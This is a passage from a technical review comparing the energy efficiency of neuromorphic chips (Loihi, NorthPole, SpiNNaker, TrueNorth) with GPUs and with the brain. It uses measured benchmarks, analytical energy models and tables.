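Loihi 2 has a clear lead when generating text, because each token depends on the one before and the GPU has to fetch all the weights for a single token. When reading a prompt, the GPU already has all the tokens and can process many in parallel. Each fetch of the weights then serves many tokens, as it does with batching, and the H100 ran the same model 13 times faster than Loihi 2 on a quarter of the energy per token. The same difference applies to state-space models, a related family that also carries a fixed-size state. A GPU handles a stored sequence efficiently in parallel, while Loihi 2 is better suited to a stream that arrives one item at a time.

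The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary estimates. Abreu and colleagues implemented one block of the model on a single chip and used a 32-chip system to characterise performance. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024) gives a much better result for a model of this type on Loihi 2, 59.4 tokens per second at 70.8 mJ per token. The two energy figures differ almost sixfold, so the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

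Across six standard language tests, the adapted model averaged about 40%, compared with 41% for the transformer of equal size and 51% for Qwen. Its twofold energy saving over Qwen therefore comes with clearly lower scores, although better training might close some of the gap.

### NorthPole: local memory without spikes

IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use spikes, so researchers can use it to test the effect of local memory separately from the effect of spikes. It holds all of a network's weights in 192 megabytes of memory spread among its 256 cores. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes running a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 14 layers occupies one card, and the output stage takes two. The weights stay in place, so only a small set of intermediate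 results passes between cards.

| Machine | Sequences at once | Time per token | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 1,720 mJ |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 209 mJ |
| Nvidia L4 | 1 | 9.3 ms | 670 mJ |
| Nvidia L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 52 mJ |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 24 mJ |

The headline result is a 73-fold energy advantage over the H100, but it compares NorthPole running 28 sequences with the GPU running one. Against an H100 running 16 sequences, the advantage is about ninefold. Against an L4, a low-power GPU, running 64 sequences, it is 2.2-fold, though the L4 then takes 47 times longer per token. Appuswamy and colleagues assigned each GPU the same power at every batch size because they could not measure it separately, which probably overstates the energy used for small batches. In the Loihi 2 comparison, an H100 generating one sequence drew only about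 135 watts, rather than the 700 watts assumed here.

NorthPole also needs several users at once to be efficient. A single sequence would pass through the cards one at a time, leaving most of them idle. At 1 millisecond per token and the full 672 watts, it would use about 660 mJ per token, roughly the same as the L4 with one sequence. The true figure would be lower because idle cards draw less than full power, but even with local memory, keeping the machine busy evidently still saves energy.

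Even with these qualifications, the result is strong. NorthPole beat the GPUs on both energy and speed, even though it uses a 12-nanometre process and they use 4- to 7-nanometre ones. It computed with 4-bit numbers where the GPUs used 16-bit ones, but lost almost no accuracy. It solved 29% of a set of programming problems, compared with 30% for the original model on a GPU. NorthPole does not use spikes, and Appuswamy and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to the speed of its on-chip memory and only secondarily to the lower precision.

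The experiment also casts doubt on the H100 figures in the Loihi 2 comparison. With well-optimised software, an H100 produced 406 tokens per second from a model of 3 billion parameters. In the tests by Abreu and colleagues, it produced only 13 to 23 tokens per second from models an eighth of that size. The H100 must have spent most of its time in those tests on software overhead, so Loihi 2's 14-fold or greater energy advantage over it is unlikely to hold with better software. The comparison with the Jetson is more credible because the Jetson ran software that Nvidia designed for fast inference.

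*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, and each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds. If each copy serves 28 users, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens per second and uses about 1 joule per token. That is about 40 times the earlier figure of 24 mJ, for a model less than three times as large. Part of the increase arises because the 30 kilowatts covers whole servers, while the earlier figure covered only the cards. The larger model also needs many more cards to serve the same number of users.

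### What predicts a win

The next table lists the main tests of neuromorphic chips by energy advantage. Values below 1 mean that the conventional machine did better.

| Task and chip | Baseline (batch size) | Energy advantage | Advantage in answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin square, Loihi | CPU (1) | 2,800 | 44 |
| Sequence generator, SpiNNaker2 | CPU (1) | at least 2,600 | at least 90 |
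| Digits by pixel, Loihi | P100 GPU (1) | 1,300 | 4 |
| Sparse coding, best listed case, Loihi 2 | A6000 GPU (1) | 89 | 0.5 |
| Digits by pixel, Loihi | P100 GPU (64) | 64 | 0.1 |
| Keyword spotting, Loihi | Movidius (1) | 5.6 | 1 |
| Sparse coding, worst listed case, Loihi 2 | A6000 GPU (1) | 4 | 0.02 |
| Generating text, Loihi 2 | Jetson (1) | 2 | 3 |
| Reading a long prompt, Loihi 2 | H100 GPU (1) | 0.2 | 0.08 |

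The most reliable predictor that a neuromorphic chip will use less energy than a GPU is that the task handles one input at a time. This explains why the two results for digits differ, and likewise the two for language models. In each pair, the neuromorphic chip stayed the same and only the GPU's opportunity to share work across inputs changed. Streaming tasks, such as listening for a keyword or controlling a robot, naturally handle one input at a time. The pattern doesn't depend on spikes. When Scholze and colleagues ran matrix multiplications without them, SpiNNaker2 used less energy than an Nvidia A100 on a single input but more on 512 inputs at once.

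Neuromorphic chips also compare better on small models. A network that fits on one chip avoids the slow links between chips that hampered Loihi's larger image networks, its route searches and its largest LASSO problems, and a small job leaves most of a GPU unused. Small models also need less memory, which Davies and colleagues estimate costs about 100 times as much per bit on a processor chip as in standard external memory. For that reason, they expect the first commercial uses to be in sensors and robots.

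The evidence that sparse activity saves energy is weaker than the idea's prominence in the field suggests. In the sparse-coding test, the cleanest measurement, sparsity saved at most about half of Loihi 2's energy. It could matter more in networks whose activity varies over a wider range, and the survey's best results all come from recurrent networks, many of them sparse. But those tests changed the algorithm, the hardware and the quality of the baseline at once, so they can't isolate the effect of sparsity. NorthPole's results show that a chip can have a large advantage with dense activity if its memory is close enough to its processors.

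The ratio also tends to be larger when the baseline is weak. In the keyword and text-generation tests, the baselines were low-power devices intended for such work, and the advantage was a factor of about 2 to 6. The ratios in the thousands come from comparisons with general-purpose software that used the conventional chip badly or solved the problem in a roundabout way.

None of these tests involved training a large model on a neuromorphic chip. Loihi can adjust a single layer of a network as new data arrives, which was enough for a robot arm to adapt and for a camera system to learn new gestures. The deep networks and language models in these comparisons were all trained before being loaded onto the chips. Training normally uses large batches and changes most of the weights at every step, which would make it difficult for spiking hardware.

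The tests also don't include serving a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable language models of its day. The adapted language model has 370 million parameters on a 32-chip system. With the same number of parameters per chip, the largest Loihi 2 system, which has 1,152 chips, would hold about 13 billion. DeBole and colleagues report that their NorthPole rack can support one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 14 such racks, drawing more than 400 kilowatts. Those racks would also have to compete with GPUs serving many users at once, the setting in which batching helps GPUs most.

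## When spikes save energy in theory

Task tests change the chip, the software and the algorithm at once, so they rarely show how much of an energy saving comes from the spikes. Researchers can separate these effects with analytical models. They take a spiking network and a conventional network of roughly equal accuracy, count the operations of each type in both, and multiply each count by the energy that type of operation uses. The result depends on which operations they include, and many include only arithmetic.

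### The common estimate

The usual formula has two terms:

energy = synaptic events × energy per event + neuron updates × energy per update

*SINRL* (Tretter, Flögel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that steers a robot through a crowd. The paper assumes 27.1 pJ per synaptic event and 81 pJ per neuron update on Loihi, and 300 pJ for either operation on an older Nvidia GPU. One decision then takes 3.8 µJ on Loihi and 186 µJ on the GPU, a 49-fold difference.

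A factor of 11 comes from the assumed energies per synaptic event. Most of the rest comes from counting only the synapses of neurons that fired on Loihi, but every synapse at every time step on the GPU. An engineer with a GPU would run a conventional network, which needs only one pass, so the true ratio could be much smaller than 49. It could also be much larger, because 300 pJ may be far too low for a lightly loaded GPU. An older GPU used about 170 nJ per MAC in the keyword test.

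Many papers leave out the neuron updates and count only arithmetic, usually at 4.6 pJ for a MAC and 0.9 pJ for an addition. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses these values for a network that reconstructs images from the spikes of retinal cells. It calculates a saving of about 70-fold, because the spiking network performs 13.6 times fewer operations and each operation uses 5.1 times less energy. The choice of energy values can matter more than the number of spikes. *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) assigns 12.5 pJ to each FLOP and 77 fJ to each synaptic event, which gives spiking networks a 160-fold advantage per operation regardless of how many spikes they produce.

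*NAVIR* (2026), which describes a speech-recognition system for robots, reduces the whole comparison to one line:

energy advantage = 3.7 / (0.9 × spike rate)

The spike rate is the share of inputs that spike in an average time step. At a rate of 10%, the formula gives a 41-fold advantage, but *NAVIR* acknowledges that the formula leaves out memory access. *Conjoint Audio-to-Spikes Encoding and Processing for Efficient Neuromorphic Speech Recognition* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting accuracy per spike, so that readers can apply the energy figures of their own hardware. It notes that the field has no consensus on how to report energy.

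Doubts about counting operations date back to at least 2016. That year, *Computing with hardware neurons* found that spiking hardware matched or beat conventional hardware on basic operations, but that the complete spiking system used much more energy because it needed a long series of spikes to represent each value.

### Why memory traffic outweighs arithmetic

Fono and colleagues follow the data through a single neuron. For each synapse, a conventional neuron reads an input, a weight and a running total, performs a MAC, and writes the new total back. A spiking neuron reads a weight and its membrane potential, adds them, and writes the potential back. In simplified form, their two formulas are:

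conventional energy = synapses × (4 memory accesses + 1 MAC)

spiking energy = synapses × spikes per synapse × (3 memory accesses + 1 addition) + neurons × time steps × (2 memory accesses + 1 MAC)

If memory accesses dominate and all use the same energy, a synaptic event uses about three-quarters as much energy as a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), compared with a fifth in the common estimate. The last term covers the leak at each time step.

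Conventional chips can also avoid many of these accesses. Their order of operations is known in advance, so they can copy a weight into a small local memory and use it many times before fetching the next one. Spikes arrive in an unpredictable order, which makes such reuse much harder. Fono and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis by Dampfhoffer and colleagues, which used the layout of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. With a single time step, the spiking version used less energy only when there were fewer than about 0.4 spikes per synapse.

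*Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compares the common estimate of energy savings with a more detailed model for six published spiking networks. The estimated savings of 10-fold to 83-fold shrank to between 1.3-fold and 6.8-fold in a simulation of a digital chip. The simulated chip skips additions for silent neurons but still fetches their data from its on-chip buffers, and it repeats much of this fetching at every time step. Keeping each weight beside the arithmetic circuits for all four time steps of one network reduced the energy for moving data by 62.5%.

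*STEP* (2025) compares three versions of a transformer for image recognition. One uses floating-point numbers, one uses low-precision activations (the signals passed between layers), and one uses spikes.

| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point | 41.8 mJ | 1.4 mJ | 43.2 mJ |
| Low-precision | 16.3 mJ | 0.2 mJ | 16.5 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.6 mJ | 5.6 mJ | 17.2 mJ |

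The spiking version uses much less energy than the floating-point version and slightly more than the low-precision version, though it would use less than the low-precision version if only arithmetic counted. But that slight disadvantage depends on storing each membrane potential with 32 bits in a 16-megabyte cache. With 8-bit potentials, the spiking version's memory energy would fall to about 1.4 mJ, and its total energy would be about a fifth lower than the low-precision version's. The model also leaves out the energy of fetching weights, so it can't show which network uses less energy overall.

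Some recent estimates do include the energy used to access weights. *SpikeQ* (2026) adds separate terms for reading weights, sending spikes and updating neurons, and *ShiftLIF* (2026) includes weight access and spike movement in its energy per event. But both mainly compare spiking networks with one another, so they provide little evidence about whether a conventional network would use less energy.

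### Matching each spiking network with a conventional twin

*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides the most careful comparison. It pairs each spiking network with a conventional one that has the same layers and weights, and gives the conventional network's activations only as many bits as the spikes can represent.

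The match works for rate coding, in which the number of spikes carries the information. Suppose a neuron doesn't leak and subtracts its threshold θ whenever it fires. If input i sends k spikes through a weight w over the whole run, the number of output spikes is

n = ⌊(Σ w·k) / θ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, with a threshold of 1, three spikes through a weight of 0.4 and four through a weight of 0.3 add up to 2.4. The neuron fires twice and keeps the remaining 0.4 as its potential. A conventional neuron can compute the same total in one pass and round it down to 2.

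Over T time steps, a neuron can fire anywhere from 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 possible outputs. The twin therefore needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up to a whole number. For example, it needs 3 bits for five time steps and 4 bits for 15. The proof also requires each step's total input to be at least zero and below the threshold. Real networks don't always meet these conditions, but in the paper's tests, the twins' accuracies differed by less than two percentage points.

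Yan and colleagues then add up the energy for each connection. In the setting they call typical of neuromorphic hardware, sending a spike as a packet to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, a figure based on Loihi. A conventional network can send its activations in a fixed order without addresses, which takes 0.25 pJ per bit. Either network may use whichever method takes less energy. An addition takes about 0.054 pJ. Fetching a weight takes the same energy in both networks, but the spiking network fetches a weight once per spike. Each spiking neuron also reads and writes its potential at every step.

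At T = 5, with 4-bit weights and 80% of the twin's activations at zero, the two networks use the same energy when

5 × s × (3 + w + 0.054) = 3 × 0.25 + w + 0.2 × m

Here s is the spike rate, w is the energy of fetching a weight and m is the energy of a MAC, with both energies in pJ. The paper's thresholds imply values of about 0.15 for w and 0.07 for m. With these values, the equation becomes 16.0 × s = 0.914, which gives a spike rate of 5.7%. This agrees with the break-even rate that Yan and colleagues report for a neuron with 4,096 inputs. The energy of reading and writing potentials hardly affects this rate, because it is spread over thousands of inputs.

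### A small layer on either side of the threshold

For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 output neurons has 10,000 connections. In this example, 200 of the twin's 1,000 input activations are nonzero. Over five time steps at a spike rate of 4.5%, the spiking version has 10,000 × 5 × 0.045 = 2,250 synaptic events. At 10%, which Yan and colleagues consider typical of published networks, it has 5,000.

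| Energy used for | Conventional twin, 3-bit | Spiking, 4.5% | Spiking, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving signals | 7.50 nJ | 6.75 nJ | 15.00 nJ |
| Fetching weights | 1.50 nJ | 0.34 nJ | 0.75 nJ |
| Arithmetic | 0.14 nJ | 0.12 nJ | 0.27 nJ |
| Total | 9.14 nJ | 7.21 nJ | 16.02 nJ |

The spiking layer uses 21% less energy than its conventional twin at the lower spike rate and 75% more at the higher one. The common estimate, which assumes 4.6 pJ per MAC and 0.9 pJ per addition, would give 46 nJ for the conventional layer and 4.5 nJ for the spiking layer at a 10% spike rate. That tenfold advantage becomes a clear loss once the model includes communication and uses low-precision activations for the conventional network.

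The spike rate also has a lower limit. Every non-zero activation needs at least one spike, so if 20% of activations are non-zero, the rate over five steps can't fall below 4%. The spiking network therefore saves energy only at rates between 4% and 5.7%, so its active inputs must send fewer than about 1.4 spikes each, on average. Yan and colleagues measured about 1.8 spikes per active input over five steps in VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

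They fed recorded activity from several networks into the same energy model, with somewhat different assumptions about routing and weight reuse. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder image sets, and SST-2 tests whether a language model can recognise the sentiment of a sentence.

| Network and task | Time steps | Spike rate | Spiking energy relative to twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
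| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 9.5% | 1.64 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Language model, SST-2 | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Language model, SST-2 | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

The language models spike so often that both versions do better by sending every signal in a fixed order. The spiking version then sends 15 bits for every 4 the non-spiking version sends, which explains almost all of the 3.76-fold difference. A spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model gives nearly the same ratio.

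*Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) also includes data movement but finds that a spiking language model can use up to 78.5% less energy than one compressed with GPTQ, a method that compresses a model's weights but leaves its activations at higher precision. It is much harder for a spiking model to use less energy than an equivalent non-spiking model whose activations have only a few bits.

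The 5.7% threshold depends heavily on the energy of sending a spike. Yan and colleagues changed their assumed energies one at a time by 50% in either direction. Changing the data-movement energies shifted the threshold to between 3.4% and 10.8%. Changing the energy of arithmetic, the only energy many common estimates count, shifted it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Their two communication figures also come from different sources. The 3 pJ for a packet includes Loihi's addressing and routing, while the 0.25 pJ comes from their own measurements of a simpler on-chip network. In their baseline, a bit sent as a packet uses 12 times as much energy as one sent in a fixed order, and the spiking network uses less energy in only one of 12 VGG16 tests. If the factor were 4, it would use less in 11. Designers of spiking chips can therefore save more energy by improving the efficiency of packets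 than that of additions.

A neuron can also represent a value by the timing of a single spike instead of by the number of spikes. With this code, the spiking network uses less energy than its twin in seven of the 12 tests, and in the best case only 66% as much. However, Yan and colleagues calculated this from recorded activations, so it doesn't show that a network trained to use the code would be equally accurate.

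### Are time steps just another kind of bit?

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?*, argue that time steps and activation bits are largely interchangeable. A chip can process a 4-bit activation one binary digit at a time, adding a weight for each 1 and skipping each 0. A spiking network with four time steps does nearly the same thing. Shen and colleagues therefore propose measuring the work at each synapse with a "Bit Budget":

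Bit Budget = time steps × bits per weight × bits per spike

In some spiking networks, a spike can carry more than one bit, so a designer can use fewer time steps with more bits per spike. On FPGAs, the energy per synaptic operation rose roughly in line with the Bit Budget.

Shen and colleagues treat a network with T time steps as comparable to one with T-bit activations, but this equivalence is closer for hardware than for information. A 4-bit number can represent 16 values because its digits stand for 1, 2, 4 and 8. Four equally weighted spikes can represent only five values, from 0 to 4, so rate coding uses a Bit Budget inefficiently. Yan and colleagues instead match T time steps to about log₂(T + 1) bits, which at 15 steps is 4 bits rather than 15.

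The FPGA tests support this for still images but not for data from an event camera, whose pixels send signals only when their brightness changes. All the networks below have 8-bit weights. Speed hardly varied within each set.

| Data | Bits per spike | Time steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, still images | 1 | 4 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, still images | 2 | 2 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, still images | 4 | 1 | 96.4% |
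| DVS-CIFAR10, event camera | 1 | 16 | 80.3% |
| DVS-CIFAR10, event camera | 2 | 8 | 80.1% |
| DVS-CIFAR10, event camera | 4 | 4 | 69.1% |
| DVS-CIFAR10, event camera | 8 | 2 | 51.3% |

A still image is the same at every step, so extra steps add only precision, which extra bits provide more efficiently. With an event camera, each step contains new information, and replacing steps with bits loses some of it. The loss varies by task. When Shen and colleagues replaced sixteen 1-bit steps with a single 16-bit step on another event-camera dataset, which records hand gestures, accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 95.5%.

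### State carried through time

These results suggest that the case for spiking networks is strongest when new data arrives at every time step. The break-even calculation assumes that a network spends several steps on the same input. With new data at every step, the network no longer repeats itself, and the membrane potential keeps a summary of earlier inputs. In the model by Yan and colleagues, with 8-bit weights, the break-even rate rises from 8.2% at three time steps to 29.7% at one. However, the twin in the one-step case has only 1-bit activations, and a conventional network for the same stream would probably need more bits.

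Measurements on streaming tasks are consistent with this argument. When Loihi processed digits one pixel at a time, it still used 64 times less energy than a GPU after batching, though it was less accurate. Tretter and colleagues cite two robot-control experiments in which Loihi used 75 and 140 times less energy or power than a Jetson TX2 running a conventional network. These results compare whole machines, so some of the advantage must come from Loihi's low power and local memory.

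Networks without spikes can also carry state. The language model adapted for Loihi 2 did so with whole numbers, and state-space models do so on GPUs. *LongSpike* (2026) combines a state-space model with spikes and processes long texts at an average spike rate of about 6.5%. That low rate is promising, but the paper estimates the energy saving from operation counts and does not measure it on a chip.

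### Sparse inputs and silent neurons

Event cameras also produce fewer signals, which should suit hardware that works only when a spike arrives. *To Spike or Not To Spike* concludes that conventional networks currently process static data more efficiently, but that event cameras and artificial ears need more investigation. However, the analytical model in *Estimation Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks on neuromorphic hardware* (2023) gives spikes a six- to eightfold advantage on still, moving and event-based data alike. The similar advantage across all three suggests that sparse input is not the main source of the saving.

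In the sparse-coding test on Loihi 2, silencing more neurons cut the chip's energy use by at most about half, which is a much smaller saving than the common estimate's ratios would suggest.

Another argument for spiking networks is that neuromorphic chips such as TrueNorth and Loihi look up a neuron's synapses only after it fires, so they never fetch weights for silent neurons. The digital simulation by Bhattacharjee and colleagues can fairly be criticised for omitting this saving, but the model by Yan and colleagues includes it. In the small layer above, the saving reduces the energy for weights from 1.50 to 0.34 nJ at the lower spike rate.

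The benefit would be larger if the weights were stored in main memory, where reading a 4-bit weight takes 20 pJ at 5 pJ per bit. By the break-even equation, a conventional network that fetches every weight would then use more energy than a spiking one at any spike rate below about 18%. If the conventional network also skips the weights of its zero activations, the threshold falls back to about 5%. So the saving comes from skipping zeros, which doesn't require spiking hardware, as the cortical benchmark also showed.

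Neither Yan and colleagues nor Fono and colleagues include idle power, though it often determines which real machine uses less energy. A neuromorphic chip can therefore use less energy than a conventional one on a small task even if its spike rate is well above the theoretical threshold, but much of the saving then comes from its low idle power.

### Analog circuits

Analog hardware avoids several of the energy uses counted in these models. In an analog crossbar, such as an array of memristors, voltages and currents do the arithmetic where the weights are stored, so the circuit doesn't have to fetch them.

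Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran their six networks through a simulator of such a chip. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 25-fold, larger than on the digital chip for every network but well below the original estimates. Energy use still rose in proportion to the number of time steps, and small electrical errors built up from one step to the next. Adjusting the network to the hardware reduced the resulting loss of accuracy to 1.2%.

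Analog synapses don't remove the energy used to move spikes, which is the largest share in the model by Yan and colleagues. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), communication between neuromorphic circuits remains digital even when the synapses are analog. In the small layer at a 4.5% spike rate, moving spikes takes 94% of the energy, so eliminating weight fetches and arithmetic would save only 6%. The saving would be larger on a chip like TrueNorth, which sends each spike once to a whole group of neurons, because the model counts a separate delivery for every connection.

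Measurements offer mixed support for analog hardware. DYNAP-SE, which has analog neurons, uses 17 pJ per synaptic event, compared with 26 pJ for the digital TrueNorth. But Neurogrid, which also has analog neurons, uses 941 pJ. On Spikey, most of the chip's power went to the digital circuits that carry spikes in and out of the analog network, as the model would predict.

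## How far the machines are from the brain

Comparing a machine with the brain requires knowing how much energy the brain uses per synaptic event. The usual estimate divides the brain's power by the number of synaptic events it handles each second. This gives a far lower figure than that of any complete machine, but how much lower depends on a few debatable choices.

### The brain's energy per synaptic event

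If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives 0.7 spikes per second, it handles 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. At 20 watts, this gives

20 W / (7 × 10¹³ events per second) ≈ 290 fJ per event

for the lower number of synapses and 29 fJ for the higher one.

Researchers who simulate the cortex often use a wider range, 19 to 760 fJ, from *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada et al., 2018), which considers the cortex alone. Mammalian brains use about 0.3 watts per billion neurons. The cortex uses roughly half of that power and has about a fifth of the neurons, so 200 million cortical neurons share 0.15 watts. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses, this works out to 19 fJ per synaptic event at 4 spikes per second and 760 fJ at 0.1 spikes per second. The lower rate comes from recordings of individual cells, which include neurons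 that hardly ever fire and that electrodes placed outside the cells tend to miss.

The whole 40-fold range therefore comes from uncertainty about the firing rate. Because the power is fixed, a lower firing rate means more energy per event, which makes the brain look less efficient, just as low activity does for a chip.

Attributing all of the brain's energy use to synaptic events is only a convention, because much of the energy is used for other things. Ostrau, Klarhorst and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure*, break down the brain's energy use by counting molecules of ATP, which supply cells with energy. They start from estimates for rat cortex and adjust them for larger human neurons. They assume that the average neuron has 2,000 outgoing synapses and fires 4 times per second.

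| Use of energy | Power per neuron | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sending spikes | 78.6 pW | 32% |
| Transmission at synapses | 65.4 pW | 26% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 57.7 pW | 23% |
| Housekeeping | 47.5 pW | 19% |

At 250 picowatts (1 pW is 10⁻¹² watts) per neuron, 86 billion neurons would use 21.5 watts, close to the measured power of a human brain.

This neuron causes 8,000 synaptic events per second, so its total energy budget is 31 fJ per event. Transmission at the synapse uses only about 8 fJ of that. Adding each synapse's share of the energy for the spike brings the figure to 18 fJ. The remaining 13 fJ goes to maintaining the resting voltage and to housekeeping, which is a kind of idle power.

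Measurements of a whole machine should be compared with the brain's whole energy budget. Leaving out idle power on both sides changes the result little. Van Albada and colleagues cite an earlier SpiNNaker measurement in which subtracting the baseline reduced the energy per event from 20 nJ to 8 nJ. With the brain's idle power also left out, the ratio of machine to brain falls from about 650,000 to 450,000.

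Kipelkin, Kamenko and Ivošević (2026) report that the best organic memristors use about 2 fJ per event. That is less than the brain's 8 fJ for transmission, the fair comparison for a single artificial synapse, but it leaves out the circuits that a working array needs. Some array-level values in the same survey are near 1 nJ, about 500,000 times higher. The survey gives 1 to 10 pJ per event for digital spiking processors, which is well above all the estimates for the brain.

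### Scaling the machines up

Multiplying a machine's energy per event by the brain's event rate gives the power the machine would need to match that rate. The next table shows the results for four of the figures from earlier sections.

| Machine | Energy per event | Power at the brain's event rate | Multiple of 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 26 pJ | 2–18 kW | 90–900 |
| Graphcore IPUs, chips only | 13 nJ | 1–9 MW | 45,000–450,000 |
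| RTX 4090 GPU | 74 nJ | 5–52 MW | 260,000–2.6 million |
| SpiNNaker, cortical model | 0.6 µJ | 42–420 MW | 2–21 million |

TrueNorth's row is the least reliable because TrueNorth is the only one of the four machines that can't run the full cortical model. A 30-fold increase on that model, like SpiNNaker's, would raise TrueNorth's range to 55–550 kW.

Senk and colleagues put the remaining gap at five to six orders of magnitude. They compare the brain with a projected 10 nJ per event for a future FPGA system and with the 12 nJ that BrainScaleS used on a reduced model. Their range for the brain is 19 to 760 fJ, so 10 nJ is about 13,000 to 530,000 times as much, or four to nearly six orders of magnitude. The gap they state therefore fits only the lower part of their range for the brain. In 2018, van Albada and colleagues put the gap at seven to nine orders, based on machines that used almost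 6 µJ per event. The best machines have since reduced the energy per event by a factor of several hundred.

### What the scaling leaves out

The calculation assumes that energy depends only on the number of events. But a machine also has to store every synapse, including silent ones, and power the chips that store them. A TrueNorth chip holds 256 million synapses, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would require about 390,000 to 3.9 million chips. At roughly 60 milliwatts each, they would draw 23 to 230 kW, about 13 times the estimate in the table. Each chip would handle only about 180 million events per second, far too few to make the fixed power per event small.

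Loihi's figure of 23.6 pJ also leaves out about 1 watt of system overhead, according to *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026).

Ostrau and colleagues separately measure the energy used by idle hardware, idle neurons, spikes and transmission. They then scale each part up to a whole brain in which each neuron has 2,000 synapses and spikes 4 times per second.

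| Machine | Power for a whole brain | Share that is idle hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Spikey, analog | 129 kW | 92% |
| RTX 2070 GPU | 2.7 MW | 3% |
| SpiNNaker | 29 MW | 50% |
| AMD Ryzen desktop CPU | 83 MW | 47% |

Transmission on Spikey uses 11 pJ per event, which would come to about 7 kW for a whole brain. Nearly all of the 129 kW goes to keeping the hardware on. The 129 kW is an average per second of biological time, and Spikey runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so a machine with enough Spikey chips to hold the whole brain at once would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, but it would finish each simulated second in a tenth of a millisecond.

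Neither table accounts for the wiring a brain-sized machine would need. Ostrau and colleagues call their calculation naive because none of the machines has the infrastructure to connect so many neurons. Sending a spike between chips generally takes more energy than sending it within one, and a brain-sized machine would have far more traffic between chips than the cortical benchmark, which covers one square millimetre of tissue.

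The estimates also leave out learning, because the synapses in the cortical benchmark are fixed. According to van Albada and colleagues, adding a simple learning rule to SpiNNaker cut both the number of neurons per core and the input each neuron could receive by a factor of 7. Dividing the work among the cores better lowered that factor to 2.5. The brain's 20 watts already includes learning, so a machine that learned as it ran would be further behind the brain than these tables show.

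Ostrau and colleagues expect a modern manufacturing process to cut Spikey's power about 50-fold, to 2.6 kW, which is still 120 times the brain's power. The estimate for TrueNorth is 90 to 900 times. Both chips copy the brain's style of computing by using local memory and responding to individual spikes, so these estimates suggest that copying that style recovers only part of the brain's efficiency.

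Voltage and speed may account for some of the rest. A spike is about 100 millivolts high, while Loihi's circuits ran at 0.75 volts. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so charging the same wire would take about 56 times as much energy at Loihi's voltage. Olin-Ammentorp also notes that neurons can fire at most about a thousand times per second, which suits a cell that has to save energy. A digital processor runs at billions of cycles per second because it is expensive and has to do a lot of work to pay for itself.

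### The largest installed systems

The largest neuromorphic systems have around a billion neurons or more. Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. According to Intel (2024), it holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

Zhejiang University followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong. eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) reports that it has 960 Darwin3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and typically draws about 2,000 watts.

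The University of Manchester has run a SpiNNaker machine with over a million ARM cores since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. Each chip has 18 cores and holds about 16,000 neurons, so the machine has room for roughly 900 million simple neurons. Van Albada and colleagues put the power draw at about 1 watt for each fully loaded chip, plus 12 watts for each 48-chip board, so the whole machine would draw around 70 kW at full load.

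SpiNNaker2 systems are smaller so far. Sandia's machine, Braunfels, has 175 million neurons, according to Sandia Lab News. *UTSA adopts SpiNNaker2 for sustainable neuromorphic computing* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the University of Texas at San Antonio received one with more than 393 million. An installation with several racks could have at least 10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), about 25 times as many neurons as the Texas machine.

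| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2.6 kW |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2 kW |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | about 0.9 billion | depends on the model | – | about 70 kW |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 1,200–12,000 | 20 W |

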